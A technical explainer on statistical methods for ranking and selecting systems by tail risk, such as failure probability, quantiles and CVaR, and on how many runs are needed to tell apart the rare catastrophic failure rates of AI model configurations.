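# Selecting the system with the worst tail risk rather than the worst average

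## Why the average and the tail can name different systems

Ranking and selection is the branch of statistics and simulation for choosing among competing systems that can be studied only through random trials. It grew out of agricultural and clinical experiments around 1950. Hong, Fan and Luo (2021), in *Review on ranking and selection*, recount that researchers could then test whether several grains had the same mean yield, or several drugs the same mean effect. When a test rejected equality, they wanted to know which one was best, and answering that required a separate theory. Computer simulation later made trials easy to run, and machine-learning researchers studied the same problem as best-arm identification.

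Most of this work ranks systems by their mean, but someone who must decide which of several AI models is safe to release may care more about rare disasters. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a language model answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, it produces one such output a day on average. Rare outcomes also matter for other systems. *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation* (Ahn and Kim, 2025) gives the examples of engineers comparing self-driving algorithms by the probability of a fatal accident and planners comparing call centres by the probability of a very long wait.

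### Runs, losses and false selections

A system here is one of the competing models or deployment configurations. A run is one trial of a system, either a single prompt and its answer or a single episode of an AI agent at work. Each run yields a loss, a number that measures how harmful the output or episode was. The loss may be graded, for instance from 0 to 100, or binary, with 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The theory assumes that the runs of one system are independent draws from a fixed, unknown distribution. The experimenter divides the runs among the systems and then names one of them.

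There are two standard designs. With a fixed budget, the experimenter sets the total number of runs in advance and tries to make the final choice as reliable as possible. With fixed confidence, which operations researchers usually call fixed precision, the experimenter samples until the chance of a wrong choice is below a set level δ, and a good procedure needs few runs. Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, argue for another design, which minimises the expected total cost of runs and wrong choices without fixing the budget or δ. They ask whether the tolerated error should be the same when a run costs a hundredth of a cent and when it costs $100,000. The approach is attractive where both costs are in money. For catastrophic outputs it requires a price on the catastrophe, which may be harder to agree on than an error level.

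The probability of false selection is the chance that a procedure names the wrong system. It can become small long before the experimenter has good estimates of the systems themselves. Glynn and Juneja (2018), in *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, describe the contrast: the error of an estimated mean shrinks only like 1/√n after n runs per system, whereas the probability of picking the wrong system typically falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−nI). The number I is the decay rate. If the experimenter knew it, and the probability of false selection were at most e^(−nI), then

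n = ln(1/δ) / I

runs per system would keep the error below δ. With a decay rate of 0.001, an error level of 1% takes about 4,600 runs per system, and an error level of 0.01% takes only twice as many. Halving the decay rate also doubles the number of runs.

The decay rate has a formula, which Glynn and Juneja derived in 2004. Suppose that the aim is to find the system b with the largest mean loss, and that system i receives a share w_i of all runs. Let I_i(x) be the exponential rate, per run, at which it becomes unlikely that the sample mean of system i lies near x instead of near its true mean. Then, measured per run of the total budget,

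decay rate = min over rivals i of min over x of [ w_b I_b(x) + w_i I_i(x) ].

A false selection occurs when another system's sample mean overtakes that of b. For this to happen, the two sample means must meet at some value x, and the bracket measures how improbable a meeting at x is. The most probable meeting point and the system most likely to overtake b determine the rate.

An experimenter who knew all the distributions could choose the shares that make this rate as large as possible. In practice the distributions are unknown, so many procedures estimate the best shares during sampling and adjust towards them. Li and Wan (2026), in *Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection*, proved that for yes-or-no outcomes, every procedure that finds the right system in the long run, and whose shares always converge to the best ones, has an error that goes to zero more slowly than any exponential. This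 happens because there are other sets of failure probabilities, with a different right answer, under which the best shares give almost no runs to the system whose results would reveal a mistake. Misleading early results can then go uncorrected. An equal split keeps exponential decay. So does a mixed scheme that reserves a fixed part of the budget for equal sampling, and with three or more systems it can do better than the equal split. These results are about very large budgets, and Li and Wan leave open why procedures that adjust towards the best shares often do well with small ones.

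A fixed-confidence procedure would sample forever if two systems had exactly equal means, so classical procedures require the experimenter to set an indifference zone, the smallest difference worth detecting. For rare failures that zone has to be tiny, because a zone of one percentage point would treat failure probabilities of 1 in 200 and 1 in a million as the same. Glynn and Juneja show that when losses have no upper limit and no further restrictions, a procedure that guarantees an error probability below δ in every case needs an infinite number of runs on average. A harm score capped at 100 avoids this problem.

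### Four measures of the tail

Write L for the loss of one run. The simplest tail measure is the failure probability, the chance that a run produces the catastrophic outcome. With a graded loss the experimenter has to choose a threshold ν above which a loss counts as catastrophic, and then

p = P(L > ν).

The expected excess loss uses the same threshold but also counts how far the loss goes beyond it:

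E[max(L − ν, 0)].

The other two measures start from a fraction of runs instead of a threshold. Let a be the worst fraction that matters, such as 0.01. The quantile, or value-at-risk (VaR), is the loss level that at most a fraction a of runs exceed:

VaR = the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ a.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction a of runs. Financial writers label both measures by the complement of a, so that a = 0.01 gives the 99% quantile and the 99% CVaR. CVaR also has a form that is convenient for computation, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

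CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / a }.

In *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits*, Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan (2022) take this as the definition and note that the minimum occurs at t = VaR.

### Two systems with the same average

Suppose system X loses 50 in 2% of runs, system Y loses 200 in 0.5% of runs, and neither loses anything otherwise. Both have a mean loss of 1.

| Measure | X | Y | Worse system |
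|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 1 | 1 | equal |
| Probability of a loss above 0 | 2% | 0.5% | X |
| Probability of a loss above 100 | 0 | 0.5% | Y |
| Expected excess loss over 10 | 0.80 | 0.95 | Y |
| 99% quantile | 50 | 0 | X |
| 99.9% quantile | 50 | 200 | Y |
| 99% CVaR | 50 | 100 | Y |

The 99% quantile is the smallest loss that at most 1% of runs exceed. In X, 2% of runs lose 50, so the quantile is 50. In Y, only 0.5% of runs lose anything, so the quantile is 0, and it would still be 0 if those runs lost two million instead of 200. The 99% CVaR is the average loss over the worst 1% of runs. It is 50 for X, where all of these runs lose 50, and 100 for Y, where half of them lose 200 and the other half lose nothing.

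If X lost 51 instead of 50, the means would no longer be tied. X would have the worse mean, at 1.02, but Y would still have about twice the CVaR, so which system is worse would depend on the measure.

The calculation for Y depends on the exact definition of CVaR. Many texts define it as the expected loss given that the loss is at least the quantile. For Y the quantile is 0 and every run loses at least 0, so this definition gives the plain mean, 1. X would still get 50, so it would wrongly rank as having the worse tail. The definition works for continuous losses but can fail when the loss at the quantile has a positive probability of its own. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives an example. The formula in *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) fixes this by counting every outcome wholly inside the tail, plus just enough probability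 from the outcome at the boundary to make up the fraction a. For Y that means the 0.5% of runs that lose 200 and another 0.5% from the runs that lose nothing. The minimisation formula gives the same answer without this adjustment because, as *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) notes, it doesn't require continuous losses. The problem is common in test results, because most runs of a reasonably safe system have a loss of exactly zero.

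The two measures also differ in how much the verdict depends on the chosen fraction, a. Under the quantile, X is worse when a is between 0.5% and 2%, Y is worse when a is below 0.5%, and the two tie when a is 2% or more. Under CVaR, Y is worse at every a below 2% and the two tie at 2% or more, so X is never worse. Economists call this pattern second-order stochastic dominance, and *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) applied it to comparing language models. When one system is at least as good as another at every tail average, any risk-averse decision maker will prefer it or be indifferent. First-order dominance is a stronger condition, which requires one system to be at least as good at every quantile. X and Y fail it because their quantiles cross. If the tail averages also cross, choosing a requires a judgement about which losses matter,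 which statistics cannot settle.

The quantile of a total loss can also exceed the sum of the separate quantiles, which matters for systems that are used repeatedly. For example, three independent runs of Y each have a 99% quantile of 0, but the chance that at least one of them fails is about 1.5%, so the 99% quantile of their total loss is 200. This cannot happen with CVaR, because the CVaR of a total never exceeds the sum of the separate CVaRs. Tan and colleagues give this property, called subadditivity, as a reason why people in finance prefer CVaR.

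Evidence on how often the two measures disagree about real models is mixed. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scored the answers of 11 language models to 901 socially sensitive prompts and ranked the models by the mean and the 95% CVaR of a harm score. The two rankings differ only in the order of one adjacent pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher CVaR (3.78 against 3.50), and the uncertainty intervals overlap on both measures. The pair that the paper presents as a "decision flip" keeps the same order under both. Nitsure and colleagues found a larger shift for one model, Flan-T5, which came sixth by mean win rate, a common benchmark summary of how often a model beats the others, but close to last in rankings based on quantiles and on tail averages. However, win rate ignores the size of each win, so the shift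 is not purely due to the difference between average and tail.

A 5% tail is also not very deep. Angell and colleagues gave several models 313 harmful requests and counted how many requests produced at least one harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B when they sampled few answers per request. The order reversed at about 1,000 answers per request, and by 10,000, 74.0% of requests had produced a harmful answer from Llama, compared with 63.9% from Qwen. Agreement between the mean and a moderate tail measure is therefore weak evidence about outcomes that occur once in ten thousand runs.

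### Yes-or-no outcomes

Many safety tests record only whether a failure occurred. The loss is then 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and most of the differences between tail measures disappear.

When a run scores 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't, the quantile shows only whether the failure probability p is greater than the tail fraction a. If it is, more than a fraction a of runs score 1, so the quantile is 1. Otherwise the quantile is 0. At the 99% level, where a is 0.01, a system that fails once in 200 runs and a system that fails once in a billion both have a quantile of 0.

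CVaR keeps more information. When p is below a, the worst fraction a of runs contains all the failures, which make up a share p/a of it, and the rest are zeros. Hence

CVaR = p/a if p < a, and CVaR = 1 if p ≥ a.

If a is larger than every failure probability in the comparison, CVaR is p divided by a, so it ranks the systems exactly as p does. If a is smaller than two of the failure probabilities, both of those systems get a CVaR of 1, and CVaR can't distinguish them. CVaR adds nothing to p in either case, and neither does the expected excess loss, which equals p(1 − ν) for a threshold ν between 0 and 1.

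The failure probability p is the mean of the yes-or-no loss, so the theory of selection by the mean applies to it, including the decay-rate formula above. Selecting by p is difficult because p is so small. Selecting by a quantile requires a finely graded loss. Angell and colleagues used an automated grader that gives each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they count a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. This threshold turns the scores into a yes-or-no loss, which leaves only p for comparing systems. Even without the threshold, a quantile of the scores could take only five values, so many systems would tie.

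### Four configurations

Consider a developer who must compare four configurations of a model, A to D. Each run ends with a harm score from 0 to 100 and a separate verdict on whether the output was catastrophic. The true values, which the developer does not know, are these:

| Configuration | Failure probability | Expected failures in a million runs | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 in 10,000 | 200 | 0.8 |
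| B | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1.0 |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1.5 |
| D | 1 in a million | 1 | 2.0 |

A is the safest configuration by average harm and D the worst, but ranking the four by failure probability reverses the order. Both rankings can be correct because catastrophes barely affect the averages. Even if every catastrophic output of A scored the full 100 points, these outputs would contribute only 0.02 points to its average of 0.8. The rest comes from everyday faults such as rude or careless answers, and D has more of them. Removing every catastrophe from all four configurations would leave their order by average harm unchanged. More runs would make the estimated averages more precise, but this would only make the developer more certain of an order that catastrophes do not affect.

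The 99% quantile of the yes-or-no verdict is 0 for all four systems. To separate A from B by a quantile, the developer would have to pick a fraction a of at least 1 in 10,000 and below 2 in 10,000, which requires roughly the knowledge the test was meant to provide. The 99% CVaR is 0.02 for A, 0.01 for B, 0.001 for C and 0.0001 for D, so it ranks the systems in the same order as their failure probabilities.

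A developer may reasonably care about both columns. Ahn and Kim suggest first screening out systems with an unacceptable expected loss, then choosing the one with the least tail risk from the rest. The result here depends heavily on the screen. With a limit of 2.5 on average harm, all four configurations pass, and D is selected because it has the least tail risk. With a limit of 1.2, only A and B pass, and they have the most frequent catastrophes.

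Much less research covers selection by tail risk than selection by the mean, and most of it looks for the safest system. Ahn and Kim define their goal as finding the system with the smallest tail risk. They describe the search for the heaviest tail as an "inverse counterpart", which other researchers have studied mainly as the "extreme bandit", the problem of collecting the largest possible single observation. A developer who wants to know which configuration to withdraw or investigate first needs to find the worst system, and a procedure built to find the safest one may concentrate its runs on the wrong systems. With two systems, finding the safest also identifies the worst. With four, the developer has to tell A from B to name the worst, but C from D to name the safest, which takes far more runs because C and D both fail so rarely.

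## How many runs it takes to compare rare failure probabilities

For the fixed-confidence design, information theory gives a lower bound on the average number of runs needed to compare rare failure probabilities. The bound applies to every procedure that keeps its error probability below δ, whatever the true failure probabilities are.

### Evidence per run

The bound measures evidence by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose a system fails with probability p, and a rival hypothesis puts the probability at q. The divergence is the average amount by which one run favours p over q, on a logarithmic scale:

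d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The first term comes from runs that fail. They occur with probability p, and each one multiplies the odds in favour of p by p/q. The second term comes from runs that do not fail, which multiply the odds by (1 − p)/(1 − q). When p and q are both small, this factor is very close to 1 and its logarithm is about q − p, so

d(p, q) ≈ p ln(p/q) − p + q.

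For p = 2 in 10,000 and q = 1 in 10,000, each failure doubles the odds in favour of p, adding 0.69 to the log odds, and each harmless run subtracts 0.0001. The average gain is about 0.00004 per run. If the system never fails, p is 0 and the divergence is q, because every harmless run counts slightly against the hypothesis that failures occur.

Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, turned this measure into a bound on the whole comparison. Let p₁, …, p_K be the true failure probabilities, and let q₁, …, q_K be any other set under which a different system would be the right answer. If N_i is the number of runs of system i, then

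E[N₁] d(p₁, q₁) + … + E[N_K] d(p_K, q_K) ≥ d(δ, 1 − δ) ≥ ln(1/(2.4δ)).

The left side is the expected evidence against the other set. The right side is the least evidence a reliable procedure needs. Such a procedure must name the correct system with probability at least 1 − δ, and must name that same system with probability at most δ if the other set is the true one. Only the test results can cause this difference in probabilities, so they must carry at least as much information as the difference does. At 95% confidence, d(δ, 1 − δ) is 2.65, and the simpler expression ln(1/(2.4δ)), called L from here on, is 2.12.

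The inequality has to hold for every alternative set, so the one that is hardest to rule out determines the cost. To make rival i draw level with the right answer b, it is enough to give both the same failure probability x and leave the other systems alone. If system i receives a share w_i of the runs, this gives

expected total runs ≥ L / V, where V = max over shares of min over i of min over x of [ w_b d(p_b, x) + w_i d(p_i, x) ].

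For yes-or-no outcomes the hardest x is the average of the two failure probabilities, weighted by the shares. Applied to two pairs from the earlier example, at 95% confidence and with an equal split, the bound gives:

| Comparison | Runs of each system | Expected failures | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 125,000 | 25 and 12.5 | 250,000 |
| C against D | 496,000 | 5 and 0.5 | 990,000 |

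Using 2.65 instead of 2.12 raises both totals by a quarter, to about 310,000 and 1.24 million. Dividing the runs optimally instead of equally would save less than 3% in either case.

When the two probabilities are fairly close, the bound is approximately

runs of each system ≈ 2L(p + q) / (p − q)².

The comparison takes ten times as many runs if both probabilities fall by a factor of ten, and about four times as many if the relative gap between them halves. Telling a system that fails once in 10,000 runs from one that fails 10% less often would take about 8 million runs of each. Telling C from D takes far fewer, even though C fails much less often than either of the first two systems.

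A developer who did exactly the number of runs in the table and compared the failure counts would choose wrongly or see a tie in 2% to 4% of attempts, but picking those numbers requires already knowing the failure probabilities. A fixed-confidence procedure has to use the results to decide when to stop, and its guarantee also has to cover cases where the gap is smaller.

### Finding the safest system

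Bhattacharjee and Juneja (2024), in *Selecting the Safest Design in Rare Event Settings*, studied this bound as failures become very rare. They found that the failure probability of the second-safest system determines the order of magnitude of the number of runs needed. The search takes no longer if the safest system is a hundred or a million times safer than the second-safest.

In one example, three systems have failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁰. The tester runs all three equally. After some multiple of 10⁴ runs each, system 1 has failed often enough for the tester to rule it out as the safest. The tester continues with the other two, and after some multiple of 10⁶ runs, system 2 has failed several times and system 3 has not failed at all. System 3 must then be the safest. Waiting for it to fail would have taken around 10¹⁰ runs.

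The constant behind this result is easy to derive. If the safest system b practically never fails, the evidence that a rival i is less safe comes to

N_i p_i ln(1 + N_b/N_i).

This is the rival's expected number of failures, multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of failure-free runs of b. The cheapest way to bring the product up to L is to give b 63% of the runs and the second-safest system 37%, which takes

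e · L / p₂

runs in total, where p₂ is the failure probability of the second-safest system and e is 2.718. At 95% confidence this is 5.8/p₂, or about 5.8 million runs in the example, during which system 2 fails about twice on average. The result identifies system 3 as the safest but leaves its own failure probability largely open, since it has produced no failures to estimate it from.

Bhattacharjee and Juneja also allow for runs that use different amounts of compute, for example when one configuration of a model reasons for much longer than another. The bound then applies to total compute, and systems that use more compute per run get fewer runs. If a run of the safest system used ten times as much compute as a run of the second safest, the plan that minimizes total compute would run the safest about half as often as the second safest, instead of 1.7 times as often.

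Track-and-Stop, which Garivier and Kaufmann proposed, is one of the procedures that estimate the best shares during sampling and adjust towards them. It reaches the lower bound in the limit of very small δ. Rare failures make it awkward to use, because for a long time every estimated failure probability is zero. Bhattacharjee and Juneja therefore changed the early part of the procedure:

1. Run every system 10 times. If nothing fails, run every system another 100 times, then 1,000, and so on in tenfold batches until a failure occurs.
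2. Take the system with the lowest observed failure rate as the provisional leader. Several systems may tie at zero, in which case any of them will do. For each system with a higher rate, calculate the log-likelihood ratio Z = N_b d(p̂_b, x) + N_i d(p̂_i, x), where p̂ is an observed failure rate and x is the rate in the two systems' pooled runs.
3. Eliminate a system when its Z exceeds ln(2t(K − 1)/δ), where t is the total number of runs so far and K the number of systems.
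4. Stop running any system that has failed more than 20 times, even if it is not yet eliminated. In the next batch, give systems without failures ten times as many runs as systems that have failed. Then go back to step 2.
5. When all the remaining systems except the apparent safest have failed often enough, begin the final stage. Calculate the best shares from the observed rates, give the next batch to the system that is furthest below its share, and continue until only one system is left.

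Step 4 works because evidence against a system can keep growing after its own runs stop. Suppose three systems have had 100,000 runs each, the leader has never failed and system 1 has failed 21 times. Then Z for system 1 is 21 × ln 2, or 14.6. This is below the 95% confidence threshold of 17.0, so the procedure can't eliminate system 1 yet, but it stops running it because it has failed more than 20 times. If the two other systems now go to a million runs each and the leader still hasn't failed, Z rises to 21 × ln 11, or 50.4, while the threshold rises only to 18.9, so the procedure eliminates system 1 without running it again. The cut-off of 20 failures is a rule of thumb, and Bhattacharjee and Juneja say that more analysis may improve it.

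They also warn against following the bound's own shares too closely. In the three-system example, the bound gives system 1 only about 3,000 of the 5.8 million runs, which at a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ means an expected 0.3 failures. This is enough for the bound because it counts average evidence, and a failure of system 1 would be about 1,200 times as likely under its true failure probability as under the alternative that the bound considers. In roughly three out of four attempts, however, system 1 would not fail in its 3,000 runs, giving no reason to rule it out. They attribute the problem to a small δ, but by their own formula for the shares, the cause is the wide gap between the failure probabilities. A smaller δ requires more runs, which makes the problem milder.

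The elimination threshold is much stricter than the bound. With an equal split and evidence growing at its average pace, Z would cross the threshold after a little over two million runs for A against B, compared with 250,000 in the table, and after about nine million for C against D. The extra runs are needed because the threshold allows repeated checks of the results and stopping at any point. The increase is proportionally smaller for smaller δ, but at 95% confidence it exceeds any saving from dividing the runs more cleverly.

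Eliminating bad systems early doesn't much reduce the number of runs needed. Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Elimination in Active Hypothesis Testing*, added elimination to Track-and-Stop and derived an upper bound on the expected number of observations. Elimination lowers the smaller terms of this bound but not the leading term. For rare failures, its main benefit may be practical, since it avoids running large batches on systems that have already failed many times.

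Bhattacharjee and Juneja tested their procedure on three sets of simulated systems, each system having four components and failing only when all four fail. In the first set, the failure probabilities were of the order of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². In the second, they were of the order of 10⁻⁸ for one system, 10⁻⁶ for two and 10⁻⁴ for one. In the third, the two safest systems were both of the order of 10⁻⁶. The procedure found the safest system every time. This is limited evidence, because they repeated each experiment only 1/δ times, and a procedure that was wrong with probability exactly δ would make no mistakes in that many repetitions about 37% of the time. The average computing time was 0.2 seconds for the first set and 53.2 seconds for the third, where a longer time is expected because the two safest systems have similar failure probabilities.

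### Finding the worst system

The same bound covers the reverse task. Suppose one system fails with probability p and all the others fail far less often. To name it as the worst, a procedure has to rule out, for each rival i, that the rival is at least as bad. If N_w is the number of runs of the worst system, the evidence on this point is

N_w p ln(1 + N_i/N_w).

The expression is the earlier one with the roles exchanged. The failures now come from the worst system, which the procedure is meant to identify, and the rival's runs have none. With an equal split, the evidence reaches L after L/(p ln 2) runs of each system, which is 3.1/p at 95% confidence. The worst system's failure probability therefore determines how many runs are needed, whether the others fail once in a million runs or once in ten billion.

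In the example with failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁰, identifying the worst system takes about 33,000 runs of each, or 99,000 in total. Identifying the safest takes 5.8 million in total, almost sixty times as many. A developer can therefore find out which configuration to withdraw with far fewer runs than it takes to choose which one to keep.

This advantage shrinks as the number of systems grows. A search for the safest system can discard bad candidates after a few failures each, and nearly all of its runs go to the last two. A search for the worst has to run every other system long enough to show that it fails less often, so the number of runs grows roughly in proportion to the number of systems.

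A close runner-up also raises the number of runs needed. A fails only twice as often as B, so the gap between them matters more than the rarity of A's failures. With the best division of runs over all four configurations, the bound is about 275,000 runs for naming A as the worst and 975,000 for naming D as the safest. Without B, an equal split over A, C and D would need only about 60,000 runs to identify A. Still, a developer may not mind which of two similarly dangerous systems is named the worst. Separating B from C, which fails a tenth as often, takes about 99,000 runs, so showing that A and B are both worse than C takes far fewer runs than ranking A against B.

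### What a fixed budget can achieve

With a fixed budget, the quantity of interest is the decay rate of the probability of false selection. Glynn and Juneja (2004), in *A Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization*, worked out their general formula for yes-or-no outcomes. For the right answer b and a rival i, with s = w_b/(w_b + w_i), the rate is

−(w_b + w_i) ln[ (1 − p_b)^s (1 − p_i)^(1−s) + p_b^s p_i^(1−s) ],

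and the rival with the smallest value determines the overall rate. If K systems share the runs equally and failures are rare, this simplifies to

decay rate ≈ (√p_b − √p_i)² / K.

For A and B alone, the decay rate is 8.6 in a million per run. Glynn and Juneja prove that the probability of false selection after n runs in total is at most (K − 1) times e^(−n × rate), so 350,000 runs bring it below 5%. C and D need 1.28 million. Both totals are fairly close to the fixed-confidence bounds, even though the two theories measure different things. The decay rate uses d(x, p), which measures how unlikely a system with failure probability p is to produce results that look like x. The fixed-confidence bound uses d(p, x), which measures how quickly results from that system rule out x.

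When the safest system almost never fails, the best fixed-budget plan gives nearly all the runs to the second safest, because the only likely way to choose wrongly is for the second safest to happen not to fail in its runs. Under the fixed-confidence bound, by contrast, the best plan gives 63% of the runs to the safest. The fixed-budget plan makes sense only for someone who already knows which system is which.

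Classical selection procedures treat failure counts as normally distributed, an approximation that gets worse as failures become rarer. Glynn and Juneja looked for the worst of three systems with success probabilities of 0.92, 0.99 and 0.99, or failure probabilities of 8%, 1% and 1%. The exact formula gives the worst system 49% of the runs, but the normal approximation gives it 66%. When the success probabilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, the two methods agree to within 0.1 percentage points. Averaging the results in batches, a common way to make them look more normal, doesn't help, because it multiplies all the exact rates by the same factor and so doesn't change the best shares.

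Glynn and Juneja also give a budget for a developer who knows only that the right answer differs from every other system by at least some gap Δ. An equal split is then sufficient if the total number of runs is at least

K ln((K − 1)/ε) / (−ln(1 − Δ²)),

where ε is the tolerated error probability. For four systems, a gap of 1 in 10,000 (the difference between A and B) and an error of 5%, the rule demands 1.6 billion runs. Knowing the actual probabilities would bring this down to about 950,000. The rule is so cautious because it has to cover the hardest case, in which the two probabilities lie on either side of one half and the results are as noisy as they can be. For rare failures it therefore helps far more to know a ratio, such as "at least twice as often", together with a rough level, than to know an absolute gap.

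As failures become rarer, the decay rate falls towards zero however the developer divides the runs. Ahn and Kim (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Ordinal Optimization*, proved this for the problem of finding the safest system when losses are graded and a failure is a loss above a threshold ν. Their proof shows that the best achievable rate is at most about the failure probability of the second-safest system, which goes to zero as ν rises. This bound agrees with the fixed-confidence result.

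A simple argument leads to the same limit. Even if the second-safest system received all n runs, it would produce no failures with probability (1 − p₂)^n, or about e^(−p₂n), and the results would then not show that it is less safe than the safest system. Ahn and Kim assume that the safest system's failure probability becomes negligible compared with the others as ν rises, but this argument doesn't need that assumption. It also works for the search for the worst system, with that system's failure probability in place of p₂.

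Ahn and Kim illustrated the effect with ten systems. In one version, the losses followed exponential distributions, with a mean of 2 for the safest system and 3 for the other nine. In the other, the losses followed normal distributions with the same means and standard deviations. They allocated up to about 4,000 runs among the systems in the best possible proportions, calculated from the true distributions, and raised the threshold in steps from 6 to 11. In both versions, the probability of false selection fell more slowly with additional runs when the threshold was higher.

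Under the formula for an equal split, raising the threshold from 6 to 11 reduces the decay rate by a factor of about 2.5 for the exponential losses and about 19 for the normal ones, whose tails are thinner. With exponential losses and a threshold of 11, the nine riskier systems still fail in 2.6% of runs, so the slowdown begins long before failures are as rare as one in a million. Ahn and Kim respond by assuming a known family of loss distributions, so that ordinary losses also provide information about the tail. They do not use importance sampling because its tuning depends heavily on the problem.

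### Failures of different sizes

So far every failure has counted the same. If some catastrophes are much larger than others, a developer may prefer to compare expected losses, which changes the number of runs needed. *Best Arm Identification in Rare Events* (Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja, 2023) studies this problem for online advertising, where most displays of an advertisement earn nothing and a few earn a lot. Its method looks for the advertisement with the largest mean revenue, and the same method finds the system with the largest expected loss if losses replace revenues.

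In their model each system produces nonzero losses with a small probability, and rarer losses are proportionally larger, so that the expected losses of all systems are of similar size. Over many runs, the numbers of losses of each size behave like independent Poisson counts, the standard model for rare events. The divergence between two hypotheses about a system is then a sum over the possible sizes j:

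d ≈ Σ_j [ p_j ln(p_j/q_j) − p_j + q_j ].

When losses can have only one size, this is the small-probability formula from the beginning of the section. The procedure also requires a known upper limit on each system's losses, because otherwise a loss too rare to have appeared yet could outweigh everything observed so far.

When systems are compared by expected loss, the number of runs needed depends on the system that fails most rarely. Suppose X loses 100 once in 1,000 runs and Y loses 50,000 once in a million, giving expected losses of 0.1 and 0.05. Ten thousand runs of each would produce about ten failures of X and probably none of Y, which is good evidence that X fails more often but little evidence of which expected loss is larger. If Y failed three times in a million runs, its expected loss would exceed X's, and it takes millions of runs to tell these two rates apart. Comparing expected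 losses therefore removes the advantage of searching for the system most likely to fail, which is that the search can stop once that system has failed a few times.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues distinguish five cases for the best way to divide runs among systems, depending on which systems have the rarest losses. In most cases, a system that is neither the leader nor the runner-up needs only enough runs to produce a handful of losses. The leader receives more than that when another system has rarer losses. Its number of runs is then on the order of the geometric mean of its own waiting time and that of the system with the rarest losses. For X and Y, this is about 30,000 runs of X, enough for some 30 failures, while Y needs on the order of a million runs. When the leader is the only system with the rarest losses, the runner-up receives the extra runs instead.

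The Poisson approximation speeds up Track-and-Stop, which otherwise has to solve a slow optimisation problem repeatedly while it waits for informative results. In four tests at 99% confidence, the faster version cut computing time by a factor of 6 to 15 but needed 2% to 13% more runs. In the largest test, it saved about two minutes of computing and used 1.9 million more runs. That may be acceptable if each run is one display of an advertisement, but if each run is a long AI agent episode, the extra runs would cost far more than the computing time they save.

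## What can be concluded from few or no failures

A test of ordinary size produces very few catastrophic failures. If a developer runs each of the four configurations from the first section 10,000 times, A fails twice on average, B once, and C and D usually not at all, so the counts might well be 2, 1, 0 and 0. In about 4% of such tests, none of the four fails. The developer must decide what can be concluded from such counts about each system and about how the systems rank.

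### The bound after a clean test

A system with failure probability p gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability is about 3/n. A system with a higher failure probability would fail at least once in more than 95% of such n-trial tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) traces this "Rule of Three" to articles from 1981 and 1983. With no failures, the 99% bound is about 4.6/n. The 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 10.5/n after five.

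After 10,000 clean runs the bound is 3 in 10,000, which is higher than A's true failure probability, so a clean record for D does not show that D is safer than A. A model with such a record could still produce 300 catastrophic outputs a day if it answers a million queries daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean runs.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated answers to the same prompt are not. Suppose a tester draws 100 prompts and samples 100 answers to each. In the extreme case where each prompt either always or never triggers a failure, the test contains only 100 independent observations, so the bound is 3% rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 independent runs would give. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks with grouped questions in *Position* and found that only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave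 intervals with the right coverage at all sample sizes.

### Comparing two failure counts

Suppose two systems have had the same number of runs and failures are rare. If their failure probabilities are equal, each failure is equally likely to fall on either system, whatever the shared probability is. Given a total of k failures, the chance that all of them fall on the first system is (1/2)^k, which is 1/4 for two failures, 1/16 for four and 1/32, or 0.031, for five. Statisticians call this a conditional test because it takes the total number of failures as given. If the second system has no failures, the first needs at least 5 for a one-sided p-value below 0.05. It needs at least 7 if the second has failed once, 9 if twice and 10 if three times.

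A developer choosing the worse of two systems does not need to double these p-values, even if they decide which system to suspect only after seeing the counts and 0 against 5 would have been just as striking. If the systems differ at all, only one of the two possible choices is wrong, and among tests with five failures in total, the chance that all five come from the safer system is less than 1/32. With four systems, three of the possible choices are wrong, so a developer should require at least 6 failures against 0 in the comparison with each other system, which keeps the total chance of a wrong choice below 3/64, or 0.047.

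Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a stricter test than comparing the two systems directly. Five failures against none are enough for the direct comparison, but the intervals still overlap, because the 95% lower bound after five failures is 2.0/n and the upper bound for a system with no failures is 3/n. It takes seven failures to separate the intervals.

If two systems fail at the same rate and have had n₁ and n₂ runs, each failure has probability n₁/(n₁ + n₂) of occurring in the first system. If the first has had 1,000 runs and the second 10,000, two failures in the first and none in the second give a p-value of (1/11)², or 0.008. Two failures in the second and none in the first give a p-value of 0.83. With none in the first, the second would have to fail 32 times before the p-value dropped below 0.05.

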